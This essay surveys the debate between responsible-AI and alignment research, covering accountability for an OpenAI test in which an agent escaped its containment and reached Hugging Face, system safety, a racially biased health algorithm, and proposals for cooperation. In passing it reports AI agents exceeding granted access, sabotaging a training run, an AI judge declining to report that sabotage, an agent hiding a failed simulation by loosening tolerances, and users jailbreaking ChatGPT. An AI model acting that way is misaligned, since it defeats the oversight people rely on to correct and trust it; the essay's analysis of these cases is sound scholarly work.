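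Whether OpenAI met the tracing condition depends on who knew what. Suppose an engineer understood that an agent told to find weaknesses in software might find one in the test environment, knew she would have to answer for the result, and approved the test anyway. Then OpenAI would have met the condition, and the engineer would have made a bad decision. But suppose instead that the team that reduced the refusals trusted the containment, while the team that built the containment didn't know how capable the agent was. Then OpenAI would have had the same problem as the army with the overrated weapon.

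Tracking and tracing also need different remedies. To repair tracking, OpenAI needs an agent that stops when it reaches the limits of its task. To repair tracing, it needs someone who understands both the agent and the containment, who knows before the test begins that they are responsible for the outcome, and who can call off the test. DeBardeleben thinks that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because it suggests that a better-aligned model would be enough to fix the problem.

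Tracking is close to what alignment researchers call alignment. Both require someone to decide whose reasons count, and a system can meet either standard while serving a bad purpose. Tracking is a little broader, because engineers can also achieve it by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy it if given its own lane. Tracing covers something alignment researchers often leave out. Even a perfectly aligned agent would fail the tracing condition if nobody running it understood what it could do or accepted responsibility for it.

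### A well-behaved model and an answerable institution

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has a more practical version of this distinction. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, which would hide the problem that the scientists need to see. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows that it could damage her career. The agent has no career to protect, and although engineers can retrain it or shut it down later, that prospect doesn't affect how it acts. DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which the agent acts but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

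Alignment can make the agent less likely to take the shortcut, and the threat of liability can make its deployer more careful. DeBardeleben values both but points out that "who pays after failure" is a different question from what stops the action. He wants deployers to build their responsibility into the system in advance. In his design, one process proposes a change and a different one reviews it, sensitive steps need separate approval, and whatever carries out the change has only narrow permissions. The reviewer must be different enough not to share the proposer's reasons for misbehaving. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report it because it shared the agent's objection.

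Companies sometimes restrict access to a model even when they report that it behaves well. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour. It still offered Mythos, the less limited of the two, only through a trusted-access programme, because the model's hacking ability could cause serious damage.

DeBardeleben advises against removing the asymmetry by giving an AI system something to lose, because a system with a stake in its own future might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. Alignment researchers fear the same behavior. He also admits that a sufficiently capable system may learn to manipulate the review process, so his scheme is much more useful against the agent with the physics simulation than against the agents in the control argument.

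### What the study of accidents adds

Engineers who study accidents have long doubted that reliable parts are enough to make a safe system. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. One of its examples is software that predicts where crime will happen. Its engineers may remove the bias they can measure in the model, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will keep making more arrests there, and those arrest records may become the data for the next version.

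On this view, a person or program can control a process only with a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. Dobbe uses these four conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of automated risk scores. The system acted on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards for families who were wrongly accused.

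System-safety engineers look for hazards, the states of a system that would lead to an accident in bad enough conditions, and try to design them out. They would probably find one in the OpenAI test even before the agent acted, because the company had put a software barrier around an agent whose task was to break software. Someone could see that this was risky without knowing about the particular vulnerability.

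Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that although disasters look like freak accidents, people typically knew about the hazard and the organisation failed to act. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the space shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX and told regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. Kroll and his co-authors see alignment as an attempt to improve one component, and they reject the idea of risk "from AI".

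*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, similarly objects to describing foreseeable malfunctions as "unintended harms", and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. It draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits, so developers can keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do or, worse, what it should never do. This makes it very hard to write a complete list of safety requirements for a model meant for every purpose.

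The argument from past disasters is weaker than it looks. Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, and in any large organisation they will probably find somebody who gave a warning. To judge how reliable such warnings are, they would also have to count the ones that no disaster followed. Dobbe cautions against hindsight bias when investigators blame an operator, and the same should apply when they blame executives. But this weakness hardly helps the companies building advanced agents, because alignment researchers have publicly warned about loss of control for years, and nobody will be able to call it unforeseeable if it happens.

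System safety also offers little support to anyone who mainly wants to find someone to blame. Leveson's last lesson is that "Blame is the enemy of safety". When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, most journalists concentrated on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators identified her role as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. If Uber had replaced the driver and changed nothing else, the next one might well have stopped paying attention too. Dobbe recommends a "just culture", which fits role-responsibility much better than a search for culprits does. In such a culture, people can report mistakes without fear, and the organisation settles openly, in advance, how it will judge them.

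### A duty that nobody knows how to fulfil

Alignment researchers can reply that a duty to keep control is meaningful only if someone knows how to keep it. Telling a developer to control a superintelligent agent may be like telling a doctor in 1800 to cure tuberculosis. Responsible-AI writers themselves supply most of the premises for this reply. Porter and colleagues hold that a role-responsibility must be practically achievable, and consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over a self-driving car instantly. Dobbe adds that human controllers need a model of how the AI behaves, and the Delft philosophers require that someone be in a position to understand its capabilities. If an agent hides its goals, even a conscientious engineer may be unable to meet these requirements. Much alignment research is meant to make them achievable.

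But this reply is weaker than it seems, because people can still have a duty to leave something alone when nobody knows how to make it safe. A drug company may not sell a drug it cannot show is safe, even if showing that is impossible. Dobbe suggests that system-safety analysis could help people decide whether using an AI system is a good idea "to begin with". By the same logic, if nobody can meet the tracing condition for some class of agents, nobody should run them.

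Cohen and his co-authors reached nearly the same rule from the alignment side. MIRI goes further in a statement that Großmann quotes, calling for a halt to all AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Großmann doubts that they will ever solve it in general. He cites mathematical results which suggest that no procedure can certify a sufficiently general system as aligned in every situation it might meet. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that guarantees may be possible for narrow systems. If he is right, though, MIRI's pause might never end. He prefers continuous monitoring, with the people who deploy agents remaining identifiable and accountable for their choices.

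A duty not to build also has practical limits. Deciding which agents it covers requires knowing how agents acquire goals and when they resist correction, and the duty protects people only if every capable developer obeys it.

### What each side has to concede

The OpenAI incident counts against Dignum's claim that agents do not escape and have only what people grant them, at least if she means it literally. OpenAI granted the computing power, but the agent gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it. Dignum can still say that people created the conditions for this and could have declined to. But responsible-AI scholars should then accept that an agent can use the permissions it has to gain ones it was never meant to have, so limiting its access requires knowing what it can do with the access it gets.

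Kroll and colleagues are wrong to reject questions about risk from AI. An AI system's tendency to seek more access is a hazardous property of a component, like the tendency of the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals to fail in the cold. Someone still had to study those seals, even though the disaster was an organisational failure at NASA.

Alignment researchers have to concede that a perfect solution to their technical problem would not satisfy the tracing condition, because a company could run an aligned agent without employing anyone who understood it or would take responsibility for it. Researchers should also accept that when a system gets out of control, training a better model is only part of the repair, and that someone has to examine the decision to run the old one.

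## The case that present harms and catastrophic risks are complementary concerns

Many alignment researchers think the quarrel with responsible AI is unnecessary because work on bias and work on loss of control help each other. They may mean that the problems share causes, so finding out why a hiring tool discriminates also teaches us something about how an agent could go wrong. Or they may mean that attention to one problem doesn't reduce attention to the other, so people who read about extinction don't stop caring about discrimination. Either claim can be true without the other, just as two diseases can have the same cause while the charities that fight them compete for the same donors. Sætra and Danaher similarly separate evaluating particular risks from the politics of risk in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023).

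*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives general reasons for the two camps to take each other seriously. Today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later, so anyone worried about advanced AI should care how society handles current AI. Researchers who work on privacy or bias could also use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. These are good reasons to read each other's work, but it takes an actual case to show that the two kinds of harm have a common cause.

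### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best example comes from research on algorithmic bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for students of responsible data science in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, so alignment researchers did not invent the example to suit their argument.

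The program gave every patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could also see the program's inputs, which did not include race, and what its makers had trained it to predict.

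Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for white patients. The researchers then simulated a list without this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill there. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

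The mistake was in what the program predicted. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the makers trained it to predict medical costs, which insurers record carefully. Sick people usually have higher costs, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. The program correctly predicted lower costs for these patients, and the hospital treated lower costs as a sign of better health.

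A little notation makes the point exact. Let R be the score and Y some outcome. The score treats the two groups alike with respect to Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly equal costs but not equal health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The program did its assigned job of predicting costs well, and "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" concludes that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

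Alignment researchers call this a misspecified objective. Developers give the system a measurable substitute for what they want, then discover that the substitute doesn't match it. A more accurate predictor would not have helped, because it would only have tracked costs more closely. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors have the same worry about much more capable systems.

The case fits the views of responsible-AI scholars equally well. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports a view from Obermeyer that is close to Dignum's: algorithms do what people tell them to do, and "We should be getting angry at ourselves".

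This case is also a warning for anyone who relies on human oversight, because doctors could look at the records of patients above the 55th percentile and correct the program's ranking, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

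Changing the objective did much more. The researchers trained one new program to predict total costs and another to predict chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the cost program and 26.7 per cent under the illness program. The illness program was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost program. HealthExec reports that retraining on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Checking for this kind of error has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the same problem and used data on only 1,024 patients to work out which outcome a program should predict.

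### Where the comparison stops

The health program ranked patients and had no plan that a new objective could disrupt, so it did not resist correction, and people could retrain it once they knew what was wrong. The case supports the control argument's premise that developers can give a system a goal nobody intended, but not the premise that such a system would hide or defend its goal.

This limits how much the two kinds of research can help each other. An expert in choosing better training targets would still not know what to do about an agent that behaves well only when people are watching, and research on agents that resist shutdown would not have helped the Black patients at that hospital. The real obstacle there was secrecy, because companies usually keep such programs proprietary, and researchers without access to the data and the objective can often document a disparity but only guess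 at its cause.

It isn't clear that the program was misaligned, because the extra help was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict costs "reasonable" for that reason. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could say that the program served that goal. Calling the result a failure requires deciding that the patients' needs should have counted for more, and responsible-AI scholars have long said that somebody has to make that decision.

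Häggström recalls that within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had learned how to get around OpenAI's safety measures and make it produce racist slurs or explain how to cook methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". He thought that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear being killed by AI in twenty years should therefore be on the same side.

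ChatGPT's failures over slurs and drugs share a cause, since developers cannot reliably make a model follow any rule. A more reliable method would help both responsible-AI and alignment researchers. But in these cases people were pushing ChatGPT to break its rules, which is a different problem from a system that breaks them in pursuit of its own goal.

### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

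People often sort these harms by date, with bias in the near term and superintelligence in the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels run together four separate choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** current AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future.
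- **Certainty:** problems that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones.

Each of these questions is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. The health program was a current system with immediate and well-documented effects, yet programs like it affect millions of people. Prunkl and Whittlestone are most interested in the long-term effects of fairly simple AI. Today's algorithms might, for instance, entrench an inequality that later generations cannot undo. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions, partly because they didn't clearly fit either label.

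The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

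Häggström wants to abandon the labels because the forecasts have changed. In 2020 the most respected estimate put transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many people at the leading laboratories expected it within ten years. He has also become less keen on defending alignment research by appealing to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. He finds it roundabout to bring up people who might live millions of years from now when his listeners could be dead in a few years.

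Even with better labels, the camps will disagree on priorities, because some people want to work on well-understood problems and others want to prevent the worst possible outcome. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection is that the risk is too uncertain, which a change of vocabulary doesn't address.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

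The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of harm more directly. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative existential risk. In the accumulative version, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and the erosion of political institutions build up and make one another harder to remedy. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, some present harms are early stages of a catastrophe, and reducing them helps prevent it.

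AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of algorithms, describes a similar path in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). In its account, human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and without coordination societies fail to deal with existential threats. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model.

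That suspicion may be right, but they don't provide evidence that the two routes are equally plausible. Any step in the chain could fail to happen, and many societies have recovered from repression and the loss of democracy, so a defender of accumulative risk has to explain why AI would make the damage permanent. Anyone who dismisses takeover scenarios as speculative should hold accumulative scenarios to the same standard.

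### Two fields and one pool of attention

None of this shows that the camps can get along in practice, because they might still compete for attention. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes this as typical of the critics.

In Häggström's account, this charge depends on whether AI safety and AI ethics share a fixed pool of attention and money. If they do, any gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. But publicity for AI safety might persuade people that the whole subject matters, so that the pool grows and some of the increase reaches AI ethics.

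Growth in total coverage of AI's dangers increases coverage of ethics only if the total grows by more than safety coverage does. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 30 on safety and 70 on ethics, and the number on safety then rises to 50. If the total stays at 100, the number on ethics falls to 50. If the total grows to 110, the number on ethics still falls, to 60. It rises above 70 only if the total passes 120.

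Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethicists, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking all the attention. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers AI takeover the more serious threat, said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres cut those words when they quoted Hinton. But Häggström's own sympathies are with AI safety, and the imbalance has a simple explanation, since people in a field that is gaining attention have less reason to complain about losing it.

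He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after the open letters that spring, using measures such as web searches, social media followers and grants. Most of these measures held steady or rose. In August, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. But ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI, and AI ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

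Friedrich ran an experiment with 82 respondents in a student survey, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias and more supportive of policies against it. With so few respondents, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of safety concerns distracting from bias.

### What larger experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 different people in three online experiments in 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits), while a control group read none. The researchers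 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. In the third study, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equally significant. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

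| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (study 1, p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (study 2, p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (study 2, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and disappeared in the larger third study. This is decent evidence against a strong distraction effect, though the researchers describe the results on immediate harms as mixed. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was less careful and cited the study as showing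 that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Ratings also don't force participants to prioritize. A participant can rate every harm nine out of ten, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article uses the ratings to test the distraction charge. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following months of news coverage.

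Talk of extinction may not enlarge the pool much either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or policy organisations, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public action. They report that concern about AI rises more when people hear about lost jobs and harm to relationships and mental health than when they hear about existential risk. If so, alignment researchers who want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms, and responsible-AI scholars may be doing more to enlarge the pool than they get credit for.

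### Money, careers and legislators' time

The critics mostly complained that warnings of extinction divert regulators, funders and students from present harms. An opinion survey cannot show what these groups would have done without the warnings, and they differ in how fixed their resources are. Donors can give more in total. A student who spends five years on alignment can't spend them on discrimination, though she might otherwise have gone into finance. Competition for legislators' time is the most plausible of the three because their hours are limited.

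Loi and colleagues think that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They take this figure from a 2023 LessWrong post and don't compare it with total funding for research on present harms. Even an accurate comparison would show only that the funding was unequal. To show that AI safety had taken money from AI ethics, one would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded, which might have included causes unrelated to AI.

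Their evidence about legislators is more specific. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people worried about existential risk had access to an influential senator, but it doesn't establish whether he spent less time on present harms as a result.

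The public record from late 2023 is mixed on whether attention to existential risk crowds out present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Häggström concluded in 2024 that nobody had conclusive evidence and that the critics' certainty was premature. Hoes and Gilardi have since strengthened the case that public concern about existential risk can grow without reducing concern about present harms, but they did not study budgets, careers or parliamentary timetables.

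### When "complementary" means absorbed

Some critics would distrust an alliance even if it brought them more attention. Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other in theory. In their view, this breaks down once longtermists multiply small changes in extinction risk by huge future populations. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives, which outweighs the benefit of any campaign against a biased algorithm. Present harms then receive attention only when addressing them helps to prevent extinction. The critics also object that rights and dignity should not be treated as quantities in such a calculation.

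Häggström's decision to talk less about future generations answers only part of this. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Alignment researchers can therefore prioritize preventing catastrophe without being longtermists. Their case then depends much more on whether the risk is really that large and whether their work reduces it.

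Torres distrusts AI safety researchers for a more political reason. Torres groups them with accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions, because both movements grew out of the same futurist ideas, and expects the two to join forces as soon as they believe alignment is solved. Häggström instead sees AI safety and AI ethics as natural allies against accelerationists. He rejects judging safety researchers by the origins of their movement, but he concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety while racing to develop AI. That is a fair reason to distrust the laboratories, but not the researchers who have asked them to stop.

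The worry about absorption applies most strongly to the health case. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint alongside the study, warn that an algorithmic solution can sometimes "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They want the people an algorithm affects to help develop it. Retraining the hospital's algorithm to predict illness would get more Black patients into the program for extra help, but it would not explain why they had received less care or give them a say in what the next algorithm should predict.

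## Proposals for cooperation between the two camps

Proposals for an alliance between responsible AI and alignment differ on what the two camps need to agree on. Since 2018, people have suggested at least four answers: that AI's effects on society matter, that certain policies are good, that the AI companies have too much power, or that some research problems belong to both camps.

### Baum's realignment

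*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) argues that the two camps are opposing the wrong people. Baum calls people who want attention to go to existing AI "presentists", and people who want it to go to radically transformative future AI "futurists". Both camps include "societalists", who want to develop AI for the benefit of society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake, and Baum would rather draw the line between these two groups.

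Societalists could work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial, and build up policies and government expertise that will still be useful when the technology changes. Baum's example of such technical research is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm. The paper discussed near-term systems, but Amodei considered the problems equally relevant to advanced ones and said that people from both factions had praised it.

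Baum recommends leading with present harms, because researchers and policymakers find them easier to care about. He expects some of the people this attracts to become interested in long-term risks later. This is sensible recruitment advice for alignment researchers, but someone who works on discrimination may not want her subject used to draw people into another field.

The bigger problem is that Baum's plan requires so little agreement that it doesn't resolve the dispute. Dignum and Häggström both want AI to benefit society, but each thinks the other's public statements do harm. One of Baum's policy suggestions has the same weakness. A rule requiring developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society would still apply however the technology changed, but the camps disagree about which design that is. Baum has a better answer to computer scientists who think ethics is somebody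 else's job.

### Shared policies without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps agree on particular policies while each keeps its own reasons. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, where people who cannot settle a question of principle may still agree on what to do. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The method suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying disagreement soon.

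Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this could work:

- norms for researchers whose work others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- measures against AI-generated disinformation
- limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and how they behave

People concerned with AI's present effects and people concerned with the far future could vote for the same transparency law for different reasons. The first group may object to AI systems because companies and governments use them to watch and steer people, while the second may fear a "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

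The proposal assumes that policymakers listen more to a united community than to several quarrelling ones. Stix and Maas support this with three cases. A public dispute between two prominent scientists in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. These cases are weak evidence because Stix and Maas picked them to illustrate the point. The missile scientists also had a strong consensus on concrete policy goals, which the AI camps have yet to reach.

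Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may collapse suddenly because nobody has examined how far it extends. One likely cause would be a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Both camps might support more caution about releasing dangerous research until a company cites that policy as a reason to keep its model closed. That might satisfy an alignment researcher who fears misuse, but probably not a responsible-AI scholar who fears corporate power. They add that a hasty agreement could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.

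They think the worst outcome is a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Everyone can sign it without doing anything differently, and the signatures make it harder to discuss the disagreement openly. They therefore want agreements to stay close to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. This makes their proposal the most practical of the four, but the process has to start again with each new policy.

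### A coalition against the companies

Some people who worry about existential risk want a much broader political alliance. They argue that the camps share an opponent, the handful of companies that decide what to build and impose the risks on everyone else. In their view, it makes little political difference whether today's language models are "stochastic parrots", as some critics call them, or close to superintelligence. Companies are either using the promise of AGI to excuse the damage that unreliable systems do, or risking everyone's lives. In both cases, they say, the coalition should try to slow the research, counter the hype, and restrain the companies through competition law, lawsuits and limits on computing power.

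This is close to Dignum's complaint that a very small group makes the decisions for everybody. The two camps also have some agreement to build on. Bristow and colleagues find that they support many of the same regulations and that both think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously.

The size of the danger matters when people choose a remedy. Wind farms kill some birds, but few people want to stop building them for that reason. If AI is a useful tool with some bad side effects, stopping the research could do more harm than good, so the members of a coalition that wants to stop it need to agree on how large the danger is as well as who is to blame.

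Large coalitions also make it harder to speak frankly. An alignment researcher who thinks an AI system might deceive its makers may keep quiet because her allies would find the claim embarrassing. Two groups can also campaign together for mandatory testing, then discover that they want entirely different tests.

### Shared research problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose "critical bridging", in which researchers in the two fields state their disagreements openly and work together where their problems overlap. They do not argue for merging the communities or reconciling their worldviews. They think separate lines of inquiry may be better than a forced synthesis that dilutes both.

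The two camps share some problems, such as safeguards that interfere with one another. Researchers have found that methods for making a language model less toxic can bias its predictions against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would count the change as an improvement, while a fairness researcher might notice the bias without knowing which safeguard caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to study such conflicts systematically, including whom they harm. They also suggest joint work on what evaluations can establish, access to open models, public oversight of companies racing each other, and the risks from interactions among many AI systems.

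Critical bridging is one of four ways they think the fields can deal with each other. The others are radical confrontation, in which one side tries to discredit the other; disengagement, a refusal to discuss the disagreement; and compartmentalised coexistence, in which the fields share conferences and committees but talk past each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers available by July 2025, about half from each field, to find out how common each mode is. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discussed the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combined the two fields' concerns), and a score of 3 or 4 counted as high. They left out 19 papers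 whose full text they could not obtain.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged, but a paper can be scored this way without anyone having refused to talk. For example, a paper on how image classifiers cope with noisy data counts as disengaged because it never mentions AI ethics, though it has no obvious reason to.

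The scoring also fits poorly with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's description of coexistence as an appearance of unity without real integration, because a paper needs a high integration score to be placed in that category. A paper could show in detail that a problem is both an ethical and a safety problem, and still be classed as coexistence because it did not discuss the other field's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work on such shared problems, and some of those 72 papers may already do so.

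Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. This supports Häggström's impression that most of the hostility comes from AI ethics, and is better evidence than his own reading. But the examples of confrontation include the argument that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is a substantive objection that alignment researchers should want to answer.

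The classification is only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, along with 100 that it had classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Wherever they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

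They call this an independent human verification, but people who read the model's reasons before settling on a score are not independent of it, so the first pair of numbers is the better guide. The sample of disengaged papers is also only 100. Even if the model classified all of them correctly, by ordinary statistical standards it could have misclassified up to about 3 per cent of the rest, or roughly 100 papers. Most papers would still ignore the other field, but the number that engage with it could be well above 163.

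The two fields usually engage with each other over values. Around a third of the bridging papers and a similar share of the confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers tend to use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to answer a question about whose values it should follow. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No bridging or confrontational papers dealt with robustness against deliberate attacks, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did. One of the two researchers assigned the topic labels behind these figures, and nobody independently checked the labels.

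### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped links between people who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1 per cent of these links join people in the same camp.

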